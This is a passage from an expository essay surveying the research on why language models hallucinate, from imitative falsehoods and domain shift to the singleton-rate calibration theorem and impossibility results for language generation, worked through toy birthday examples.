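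Hewitt and colleagues describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform smoothing distribution. This is an idealization, but it explains why truncation, which discards improbable tokens before sampling, improves text: it removes much of the smoothing. Their own method drops every token whose probability is below a threshold that falls as the distribution becomes more spread out. With the settings they suggest, the threshold for Boris is 0.0009. Each wrong date has a probability of about 0.00055, so the method removes all of them and leaves 14 March. For Goran, a model trained on a large corpus might give every date a probability of 1/365, or about 0.0027. The threshold then falls to about 0.00008 and every date survives, so truncation cannot help when the model has no information about which answer is right.

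Researchers can't measure leakage directly without knowing p, and nobody knows p for a natural language. LeBrun and colleagues therefore created an artificial language by training a transformer on 1.5 million sentences from the web and using its output as the language for other networks to learn. The new networks gave too little probability to unseen sentences from the language, especially rare ones. Training them on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall but did not remove it.

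To find where the missing probability went, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, such as swapping or deleting tokens. The network gave the heavily edited versions too much probability. This is good evidence that leakage occurs even with plenty of data, at least in networks the size of GPT-2. But heavily edited sentences are mostly garbled, so the experiment doesn't measure how much probability leaks to fluent falsehoods like an invented birthday.

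### Falsehoods that follow the distribution

For some questions, models that matched p more closely made more false statements, so hallucination is not simply departure from p. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. It uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on the training distribution. Other errors come from failing to learn the pattern in the training data. In the paper's example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A closer fit to the training distribution should correct errors of this kind but make imitative falsehoods more common.

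The results were consistent with this. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access, and the largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that you can't see anything in it, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

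Lin and colleagues filtered part of their question set by discarding questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so some of the failures may have come from peculiarities of that model. As a control, they wrote questions with the same syntax that did not involve misconceptions, and larger models did better on these than smaller ones.

These results are now dated. Bang and colleagues report that TruthfulQA has become saturated because it was included in training data, and that some of its reference answers are wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training has also made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions. But the distinction still holds, because a base model that reproduced p perfectly would repeat popular errors about as often as people write them.

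### True statements that no training text contains

A sentence can also depart from the toy corpus and still be true. "Ana and Chen have the same birthday" appears nowhere in the eight sentences and doesn't share their form, but it follows from them because both people have a birthday on 3 May.

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open problems, and a program checked every step of many of the proofs. The proofs were not in any training text because nobody had found them before. They are also correct, so a statement is not a hallucination merely because it is absent from the training text.

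These cases show that "support" has to include what follows from the training data, or what the data give good reason to believe. The test in Bang and colleagues' definition is whether a claim is "consistent with the training data". If that means the claim appears in the data, every new theorem is a hallucination. If it only means that the data don't contradict the claim, Goran's invented birthday is not a hallucination, because the corpus contains nothing about Goran.

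Outside mathematics, it is harder to say what counts as a good reason. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied this by fine-tuning five language models on sentences about made-up people. In one example, everyone who lives in Paris speaks French. The training data gave both the city and the language for a fifth of the people, and only the city for the rest. The researchers then tested whether the models would supply the missing language. In other versions, the two facts had no real connection, such as a person's sport and taste in music.

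Huang and colleagues ranked ten possible answers from 0 to 9 by the probability each model gave them, with 0 the most probable. Random guessing would give the expected answer an average rank of 4.5. With real pairs of cities and languages, the expected answer's average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. With the arbitrary pairs, it was below 2 in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and topic. The models extended both kinds of pattern, but they extended the real one more reliably. Huang and colleagues call this extension generalization when the two facts are causally related and hallucination when they are not.

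The fine-tuning sentences didn't indicate which pairs were arbitrary. Everyone whose two facts both appeared in the fine-tuning data fitted the pattern, so extending it to the others was reasonable on that evidence alone. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing that where people live affects which language they speak, whereas their sport has little to do with their music.

Valid generalization therefore depends on how strongly the evidence supports the claim. The premises of a proof guarantee its conclusion, living in Paris makes it likely that a person speaks French, and a person's name gives almost no information about their date of birth. An output's distance from the training corpus does not measure this support. That is why an independent check is so valuable in mathematics, where a program can verify a proof regardless of how probable its text was.

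### When the input is unfamiliar

Machine translation provides a clear test of how models handle unfamiliar inputs, because researchers can choose the subject matter of the training data. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Müller, Rios and Sennrich trained a transformer to translate German medical texts into English, then tested it on medical texts, software, law, film subtitles and the Koran. One of the researchers judged 100 sentence pairs of each kind without knowing which system had produced the translation. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the content of the source.

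Müller and colleagues found that a translation model trained on medical texts hallucinated in 2% of its translations of medical texts and an average of 35% in other domains. In one example, it translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as a sentence about pharmacokinetic parameters in patients with renal impairment. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) later found a similar gap.

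That output is typical of the training data. It departs from the distribution of translations of the source sentence but stays close to the distribution of English sentences in medical documents. An unfamiliar prompt can therefore lead to output that resembles the training data more than it should.

However, unfamiliar text alone was not enough to make hallucination common. An older statistical system trained on the same medical texts hallucinated in only 4% of its translations of other kinds of text. It produced less fluent text instead. Müller and colleagues suggest that the older system has an explicit mechanism for covering every part of the source, which the neural network lacks.

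*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) argues more broadly that hallucinations concentrate in situations that are rare in the training data. It studies video instead of text, using a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment given an agent's actions. Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games, and held back ten more tasks. The model's predictions can look realistic and still be wrong. In Pong, for example, a ball that has gone out of play may jump back onto the court.

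Three signals inside the model predicted its errors, including how much its predictions varied when it started from different random noise. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with the actual error had an absolute value of about 0.80. The signals also detected two kinds of failure, ignored actions and diverging scenes, with scores of 0.87 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

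But these signals measure the model's instability, and more direct measures of coverage did less well. Distance from the nearest training examples scored 0.81 for ignored actions and 0.73 for diverging scenes. The number of training frames for the task scored 0.60 and 0.53, barely better than chance. The amount of movement in the scene, which doesn't measure coverage, scored 0.93 for diverging scenes. The correlations alone are therefore weak evidence that poor coverage causes the errors.

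The experiments in which Hansen and Wang changed the data are more convincing. On the ten new tasks, the model's predictions were on average 12.4 decibels worse than repeating the last frame (10 decibels is a tenfold difference in squared error). They then trained the model further on 50 recorded episodes per new task, choosing actions for which one of the internal signals predicted a large error. Its predictions became 3.0 decibels better than repeating the last frame. Hansen and Wang note that they tested only simulated tasks and a fairly small model. Applying the results to text requires further extrapolation, since the model predicts video.

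Fifty episodes can help that much because a task has regularities, such as how a ball bounces, that carry over from one episode to the next. Birthdays have no such regularities, so adding fifty more people to the toy corpus would make the prompt more familiar without improving the guess about Goran's birthday, unless he was one of the fifty.

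## Why a well-fitted model states false facts

The cross-entropy loss allows a model to give some probability to false statements, and for some kinds of facts, such as birthdays, a well-fitted model can't reduce that probability below a certain limit. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives this limit by counting singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If singletons make up a fifth of the birthday statements in the data, a model that fits the data well should get roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it trained on was true.

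Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in September 2025 to cover questions and to allow "I don't know" as an answer. Their 2026 article appeared in *Nature*. Vempala called their work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, so its value as an explanation of real models depends on how well its assumptions hold.

### Predicting a sentence and asserting it

A language model can predict well what people write and still produce false assertions when it generates text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. Because people write sentences like this one, a phone keyboard does well to suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". A model that generates text from the same probabilities will produce many similar sentences, and nearly all of them will describe lunches that never took place.

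What Alexa Wilkins ate is an arbitrary fact because nobody can work it out from other sentences in the training data. Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones like 572 < 120523, which follow from a rule that a model could learn. Their argument covers only arbitrary facts, and they see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic ones.

### Writing valid text and recognizing it

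In the proof, V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of errors, and the error rate, err, is p̂(E). Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors, so p(E) = 0. This assumption makes the model's task easier than it is in reality.

A model can avoid all errors in this setting by always answering "I don't know" or by reproducing randomly chosen training texts, but it would not fit the training distribution well. A model with p̂ = p would fit perfectly and make no errors, but learning it would take a prohibitive amount of data. Kalai and colleagues needed to show that a realistic model with a good fit does make errors.

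To do this, they compare writing with a task that looks easier, which is to label a given text as valid or as an error. Half of the test texts come from p and are valid. The other half are errors, drawn from E with equal probability. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it labels a text valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of test texts that it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then for every model,

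err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts that the classifier labels valid.

We can check the formula on the toy corpus of birthdays. Excluding "I don't know", there are 365 possible sentences about Goran's birthday, of which one is true and 364 are false. A model without any information gives each sentence a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every sentence an error. It is right about the false sentences and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The set A is empty, so δ is 0. The formula gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

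The proof compares the model's errors with the classifier's mistakes on each side of the threshold. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are false texts that it labels valid. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds 1/|E| to 2·err_iiv. The model gives it a probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds more than 1/|E| to err.

Let B be the set of texts at or below the threshold. The classifier labels all of them as errors, so its mistakes in B are the valid texts. Since p gives no probability to errors, these mistakes add exactly p(B) to 2·err_iiv. The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this is on valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them in B and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the model's probability on B is on errors. Adding the bounds for the two regions gives the formula.

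In this sense, writing only valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. When δ is small, anything that makes true statements hard to tell from false ones will also lead a model to write false ones.

### Why training keeps δ small

An auditor could estimate δ by sampling training texts and texts generated by the model, then comparing the percentage of texts in each sample that have a probability above 1/|E|. If the percentages are 60% and 70%, the estimate of δ is 0.1.

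δ is a weak measure of miscalibration because it is a single comparison at one threshold, while full calibration requires a match at every level of probability. The model that gave every date for Goran the same probability had a δ of 0, so a model can have a small δ while knowing very little.

Cross-entropy training pushes δ towards zero. If we multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, the slope of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), which has absolute value δ. In the auditor's example the slope is +0.1, so reducing s slightly below 1 would lower the loss. If the network is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, the slope and δ are both zero at a minimum of the loss.

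However, training pushes the model only weakly toward calibration. Correcting the auditor's 70% to 60% would lower the loss by about 0.023 nats per text, or less than 0.0001 nats per token for a text of 300 tokens. The derivation establishes the direction in which training moves the model, but how close δ gets to zero has to be measured. As evidence that it gets close, Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and Vempala reprint the same measurements but caution that calibration on such a test differs from calibration of generated text.

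*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies confident hallucination as a form of miscalibration, because the model's confidence does not reflect its correctness. This use of the term is compatible with the account above, because a model can give 3 May a well-calibrated probability of 1/365 and still print "Goran's birthday is 3 May" with no sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues point out how odd it would sound to state the probability instead: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

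### Facts that appear only once

How often a model has to guess a birthday depends on how many of the people it is asked about were absent from its training data. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next observation is something new. In 1953, I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a method that estimates it as the share of observations so far that are of things seen exactly once.

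The reason is a matter of symmetry. Draw n + 1 sentences independently from the same source. The last one states a new fact exactly when that fact occurs once in the whole set. But the order of the sentences is random, so the last position is no more likely than any other to hold a singleton. The probability that the last sentence is new therefore equals the expected share of singletons among the n + 1 sentences. In symbols, if fact x has probability pₓ, both are equal to

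Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ

In practice, the share can be computed from only n sentences. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) proves that this share overestimates the missing mass on average, by at most 1/n.

In the toy corpus, the sentences about Boris, Chen, Dalia and Farah are singletons. They make up four of the eight sentences, so the next sentence from the same source has an estimated 50% chance of stating a new fact, though eight sentences are too few for a reliable estimate. Dividing by the six people instead of the eight sentences would give 67%. Kalai and colleagues speak informally of "20% of birthday facts", but their formula uses the share of training examples.

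For a person whom the training data never mention, the model's weights cannot depend on that person's birthday. The proof can therefore treat the birthday as if someone chose it at random after training had finished. Whatever labels the classifier gives to the dates, its expected error rate on such a person is then exactly 1/2. If people of this kind account for 20% of the birthday statements still to come, they alone contribute about 20% to 2·err_iiv. Substituting the singleton rate, sr, for the missing mass gives the theorem of Kalai and colleagues. With a probability of at least 99%,

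err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 counts the valid responses to each question, which are the correct date and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance variation in the training sample.

For birthdays, |E_c| is 364, so the second term is about 0.5%. With a singleton rate of 20%, the result depends heavily on N:

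| Training examples, N | Sampling term | Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.5% | 18.9% |

With a billion examples, a model with a δ of 5% must get at least about 14% of birthdays wrong. With ten thousand examples, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate, although a model trained on so little data is unlikely to be more accurate. N counts only examples of the relevant kind, here statements of birthdays, so the theorem is useful only for types of fact that have very many examples in the corpus.

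The earlier theorem of Kalai and Vempala gives no guarantee for birthdays at this level of confidence, even with unlimited data, because its bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. Each birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so the bound subtracts 82%. The theorem is better suited to facts like what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, where a huge number of combinations of person, food, place and day are false.

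The minimum error rate for a calibrated model cannot be much higher than the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorizes every birthday in its training data and spreads its probability evenly over the dates for everyone else. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is very likely to be no more than 20.0%. If a real model got 40% of such birthdays wrong, at least half of its errors would need another explanation.

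### Birthdays, capitals, spelling and letter counts

The capitals of most countries appear in the training data many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect a well-trained model to get them wrong. By contrast, Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches state facts found nowhere else. In that case, about half of the lunches in a calibrated model's output would be invented.

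Spelling follows patterns, so a classifier can separate correct from incorrect spelling with few mistakes. This makes err_iiv low, and the formula therefore allows the language model a low error rate.

Counting letters also follows a rule, yet DeepSeek-V3 failed to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, and conclude that V3 failed because it was a poorer model for this task, not because it lacked information.

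"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of trigram models, an older technique that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it assigns the same probabilities to the next word. If the two beginnings are equally common and these are the only possible endings, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

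Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations. Yet Kalai and Vempala argue that few references appear only once in the training data, because even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university's website and in several indexes. They conclude that statistics alone do not force a model to invent references, and suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model must store many other facts in the same weights.

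The same reasoning applies to the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which probably appears on more than one web page. If so, the three wrong titles the chatbots gave are not a clear example of the singleton theorem, even though Kalai and colleagues open their paper with them.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops the capacity explanation mathematically. It treats the model as a limited memory that has to assign high confidence to facts and low confidence to non-facts. When the memory is too small to keep them all apart, the best use of it gives some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. This pattern appeared in small transformers (one with only 15,145 parameters) trained on random strings, and in a pretrained language model fine-tuned on invented identifiers and real ISBNs (book identification numbers). A model guessing Goran's birthday gives every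 possible date a low probability, whereas limited memory can make a model highly confident in a false statement. For some true facts, no amount of repetition in the data would create enough room.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem covers only error-free training data. Real data contain plenty of errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to make models even less accurate. This is plausible, since a model that fits false sentences will reproduce some of them. However, Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the untidiness of real text could also make models less likely to hallucinate, for example because documents usually contain several facts.

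Since error-free data cannot support a false statement, the theorem applies whether hallucination means falsehood or lack of support. This generality has a drawback in the 2024 version, as Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation*. That version defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training data can produce, so for a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, even true statements would count as hallucinations if they were absent from Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting V contain valid texts that the training distribution never produces.

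**Facts without a pattern.** Kalai and Vempala describe their most important assumption as the absence of a pattern in the facts. In its strict form, which they call regularity, every statement missing from the training data must be equally likely to be true. They also prove a version in which some statements can be more likely than others by a limited factor. This version becomes uninformative if many people are "predictable eaters" who have the same lunch every day, because a model could learn their habits and guess correctly.

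Many facts are partly systematic and partly arbitrary. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2001 was probably born in the 1960s or 1970s, but the doctorate gives no information about the day of birth. ChatGPT named the right university for Kalai's dissertation but made up the title. The theorem applies most directly to details like the day of birth, which the rest of the corpus doesn't help predict.

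Das and Srivastava's results show how strongly the argument depends on this assumption. They drop calibration and consider a model that "innovates", meaning that it gives some probability to statements outside its training data. Suppose there are at most a million true statements and a trillion statements that the data don't contain. Under regularity, each of the trillion has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Whether the model spreads its probability over many new statements or concentrates it on a few, nearly all of that probability will fall on false ones. In this setting, a model hallucinates almost as often as it produces a new statement, and calibration matters only because it forces the model to produce new statements.

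That conclusion holds for birthdays but not for most other writing. Harmless new sentences and newly proved theorems are also absent from the corpus, but regularity is false for them because a rule or other evidence makes some new statements much more likely to be true than others.

Das and Srivastava also convert their result into a bound based on missing mass. Unlike one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, it does not weaken as the corpus grows. But the conversion divides the missing mass by the maximum number of true statements plus one. With a missing mass of 20% and a million true statements, the minimum error rate it guarantees is at most 0.00002%. The bound rules out an error rate of zero for a calibrated model, but it is too small to matter much in practice.

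**One wording per fact.** Kalai and colleagues assume that each answer can be written in only one way, as when a question asks for a date in a fixed format. They expect more hallucination when a fact has several wordings, but again don't prove it. Kalai and Vempala allow many wordings by defining calibration over facts instead of strings of tokens. This distinction is necessary because trigram models are well calibrated from one word to the next, yet rarely produce plausible falsehoods, since most of their output is gibberish. However, measuring calibration over facts would require adding up the probabilities of all the ways to express each fact. This is impractical for a large model, so a key quantity in the theorem is hard to check outside artificial settings.

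The theorem guarantees errors only when the calibration error δ is small, but a large δ does not prevent them. Suppose a model always outputs the sentence "Goran was born on 3 May", which is false, so its error rate is 1. The set A contains only that sentence, so p̂(A) is 1, p(A) is 0 and δ is 1. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is then zero.

Greedy decoding behaves this way. The theorem describes text sampled from p̂ at a temperature of 1, and any other decoding method produces output from a different distribution, with its own δ. Post-training also changes the distribution. Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for base models, and that a model can avoid them by answering "I don't know" when it lacks information. The theorem therefore helps explain why models state false birthdays, but it sets no minimum error rate for a post-trained chatbot.

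**Independence from next-token prediction.** Kalai and colleagues argue that, from a statistical point of view, a model writing one token at a time is no more significant than a person speaking one word at a time. They are replying to a popular explanation that models hallucinate because they write this way. According to that explanation, once a model has written "Adam Kalai was born on", it has to continue with a date, whether or not its weights contain the right one.

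By the chain rule, a series of next-token predictions is equivalent to a distribution over whole texts. The proof uses only the total probability that the model gives to each text, so the same bound would apply to a system that produced a whole sentence at once, if it fitted the training distribution equally well.

A certain rate of errors can therefore be explained without next-token prediction, though generating one token at a time may still cause more. Kalai and colleagues set aside computational limits and accept that a particular architecture can introduce additional errors. A transformer does a fixed amount of arithmetic before each token, and it may begin a sentence that it cannot finish correctly even though its weights contain the information.

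### Experiments with singletons and calibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact came from the film database IMDb and consisted of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 facts, drawn with replacement, and then generated 10,000 of its own. A generated fact counted as a hallucination if it was not in the full set of true facts.

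As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The lower bound on the hallucination rate is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, so the result at the highest singleton rates is consistent with the bound only if miscalibration was also high. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration increased with the singleton rate.

These results fit the theory but don't isolate the cause it describes. A bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can easily combine the details of different films, even if every film appears many times in the training data. The same defect made the trigram model confuse "her mind" and "his mind". The experiment also changed the number of different facts along with the share of singletons. In a sample of 10,000 with no singletons, every fact appears at least twice, so there can be at most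 5,000 different facts, whereas a sample of only singletons has 10,000. Part of the increase in hallucination may have come from having more films to mix up.

Miao and Kearns wrote 10,000 artificial biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. They fine-tuned four transformers on samples with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Two of the models were versions of T5, which has a separate network for reading the input, and two were versions of GPT-2, which has the decoder-only design common among chatbots. Models trained on samples with lower singleton rates learned faster, hallucinated less and recalled facts more accurately.

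Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. In one experiment, they trained the smallest T5 on data with a singleton rate of about 28%. Late in training, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same, but it kept improving slowly in a model trained without the repetition.

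This agrees with the theory, in which a less calibrated model is free to make fewer errors. But the improvement applies to text that the model generates without being asked a question. Miao and Kearns explain that repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has already learned well, so it generates uncertain ones less often. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by writing about fewer people, which would not help a user who asks about someone else. Miao and Kearns also warn that models may bring up the repeated facts too often.

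In GPT-2, by contrast, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination in both versions, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating them at both stages had little effect in any of the four models. The headline figure of 40% therefore does not apply to the decoder-only design, and deliberate miscalibration is not a reliable remedy. Miao and Kearns also tried treating the bound as an equation, with fixed weights for singletons and miscalibration, but the weights varied considerably with model type and data.

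Developers commonly remove repeated text before training, a step called deduplication. Miao and Kearns's work raises the possibility that removing every duplicate makes hallucination worse, because repetition may help a model retain facts. However, they acknowledge that too much repetition might interfere with learning rules, such as how to add 17 and 38, though they did not test this.

Das and Srivastava repeated the bigram set-up and found that the innovation rate exactly matched the hallucination rate. They then used 2,350 short customer reviews to train models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. Human and AI judges decided whether each new text could be a review, and the models' hallucination rates closely followed the share of texts that were not in the training data. However, the judges checked only whether a text looked like a review, so a fluent review of a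 meal that nobody ate would pass. The experiment therefore mainly measured how often these simple models produced garbled text.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* reports a result in the opposite direction from the repetition experiments. When training put more weight on facts relative to non-facts, the small transformers became more confident about the facts, but they also gave high confidence to many more non-facts, so hallucination rose sharply. The tasks differ, however. These transformers assigned confidence to strings that the researchers supplied, while Miao and Kearns counted errors in text that the models generated. Extra emphasis on facts in training can therefore make a model's own text more accurate while making the model worse at rejecting false statements that others supply.

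## Whether every language model must hallucinate

The singleton theorem covers only models that fit their training distribution well. Other researchers have looked for limits that hold for any language model, regardless of its design or training. Some use a method from the theory of computation to construct questions that a model must get wrong. Others study a game in which a program must produce new strings of an unknown language after seeing only examples. Their theorems are correct, but they don't prove that every model must hallucinate.

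### A truth constructed to defeat every model on a list

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, meaning that a computer program takes in a question and always returns an answer after finitely many steps. The ground truth assigns one correct answer to each question, and any other answer from the model counts as a hallucination.

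Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose three models answer three questions about numbers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 10 | 1 |
| Model B | 5 | **9** | 1 |
| Model C | 5 | 10 | **0** |
| Ground truth | 5 | 10 | 1 |

The ground truth is each answer on the diagonal (4, 9 and 0) plus one, so model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3.

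A fourth model that always gave the majority answer would get all three questions right. But it would get a fourth question wrong if we added a row for it to the table and set the correct answer to that question one higher than the model's answer. Xu and colleagues do this for an infinite list that contains every model of a given kind at every stage of its training. More training doesn't help, because the list already includes the better-trained version and a question it gets wrong.

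In a stronger version of the theorem, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The correct answer to the nth question must now differ from the answers of all the first n models. In the table, the ground truth could be 5, 11 and 2, which makes model A wrong about all three questions. On the infinite list, the millionth model is wrong about every question from the millionth onwards.

The argument applies only to a set of models that a program can list. Today's models meet this condition because their running time grows only moderately with input length. But the ground truth is then computable as well, so some slower program that is not on the list gets every answer right. No program can list all computable functions of this type, so for models in general Xu and colleagues prove only that each model has some ground truth on which it hallucinates, and another model might get that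 one right. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a single ground truth on which all computable models hallucinate. This ground truth can't be computable, since a program that computed it would be a model without errors.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the diagonal argument to conclude that hallucination-free language models are "mathematically impossible", although it acknowledges that the proof presumes a ground truth defined outside the set of models. That premise matters because the proof sets the truth after inspecting the models' answers, whereas a real fact such as Adam Kalai's birthday doesn't depend on what DeepSeek-V3 outputs. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, also object that the definition of hallucination makes impossibility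 too easy to prove. For example, a model that has seen the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s can't be sure of the next digit if the truth may continue either way.

Xu and colleagues do give examples that don't depend on an adversary. One is to list every string of n letters in a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ of them, so no existing model could finish. But most people wouldn't call failing to print them all a hallucination, and *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) rejects counting every type of error as one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing ability, which include recalling a birthday or a dissertation title.

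They also exempt models that consult search engines or databases, because these supply information about the truth beyond the training examples. The exemption makes sense only if the tool contains the answers. A model combined with a calculator is still a computer program, so it could have its own row in the table.

### Generating from an unknown language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a game between an adversary and a generator. A language in this game is any infinite set of strings, and it represents the set of valid outputs. The adversary secretly picks a language K from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, as long as each string appears eventually. After each one, the generator must output a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether that string belongs to K. The generator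 succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to K.

Let integers stand in for sentences, and suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. The adversary reveals 4, 2 and 9. K could be, for example, the integers from 2 upwards, those from −50 upwards, or all of them. The revealed numbers don't determine which, but the generator can safely output 10, which belongs to every remaining candidate. If it always outputs a number larger than any revealed so far, it never makes a mistake.

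Working out which language K is, a task called identification, is much harder. In 1967 Mark Gold proved that identification is impossible in general, even for simple families of languages. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable collection of languages, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Generating from the first candidate on the list that contains all the revealed strings can fail forever. If the first candidate is the set of all integers and K is the integers from 2 upwards, no revealed number ever rules out that candidate, so the generator may keep outputting negative numbers.

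Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead keeps a candidate only if it contains all the revealed strings and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. Each candidate it keeps therefore lies inside the one kept before it. After finitely many steps, K is permanently among the kept candidates, and every candidate kept after K lies inside K. At each step the algorithm examines more of the list and generates from the last candidate it has kept, so its outputs are eventually always valid. The algorithm therefore avoids endless hallucination in this game for every countable collection.

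### Validity against breadth

The generator that names ever larger numbers avoids mistakes by covering only part of the language. If K is the set of all integers, it will skip infinitely many of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan described this as a tension between validity and breadth and left open whether it is unavoidable.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that it usually is. They require a generator with breadth to be capable of producing every string of K that the adversary has not yet revealed. The integers show why this conflicts with validity. Suppose a generator eventually achieves both, whichever candidate K is. The adversary starts revealing 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if K were the integers from 0 upwards. At some point the generator must rule out all negative numbers, or it would not be valid for that K. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the generator has ruled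 out everything below −1, then reveals −2, and so on. In the end the adversary has revealed every integer, so K is the set of all integers. Yet at infinitely many moments the generator had ruled out infinitely many members of K. (This adapts an argument that Kleinberg and Mullainathan use against identification.)

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for every collection that can't be identified, provided the generator writes one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each. The result covers transformers, including those that call a code interpreter. They report that later work of their own and by Charikar and Pabbaraju removed the restriction on the type of generator.

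However, their definition counts a string as a possible output if it has any probability above zero. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a transformer sampled at temperature 1 can in principle produce any string. It therefore has complete breadth and violates validity, even if it produces an invalid string only once in 10³⁰ attempts. The theorem implies nothing about how often a model hallucinates.

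Validity and breadth conflict less if breadth is a matter of degree. One measure ranks the strings of K and takes the share of the first n that the generator ever outputs, as n grows. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that for every countable collection, a generator can be valid in the limit and still cover at least half of K by this measure. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may reveal the other half first. But a generator can score well on this measure and still miss large stretches of K. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes a stricter measure, which falls to zero if there are arbitrarily large regions of K where the generator outputs hardly any of the strings. Under that measure, breadth again conflicts with validity.

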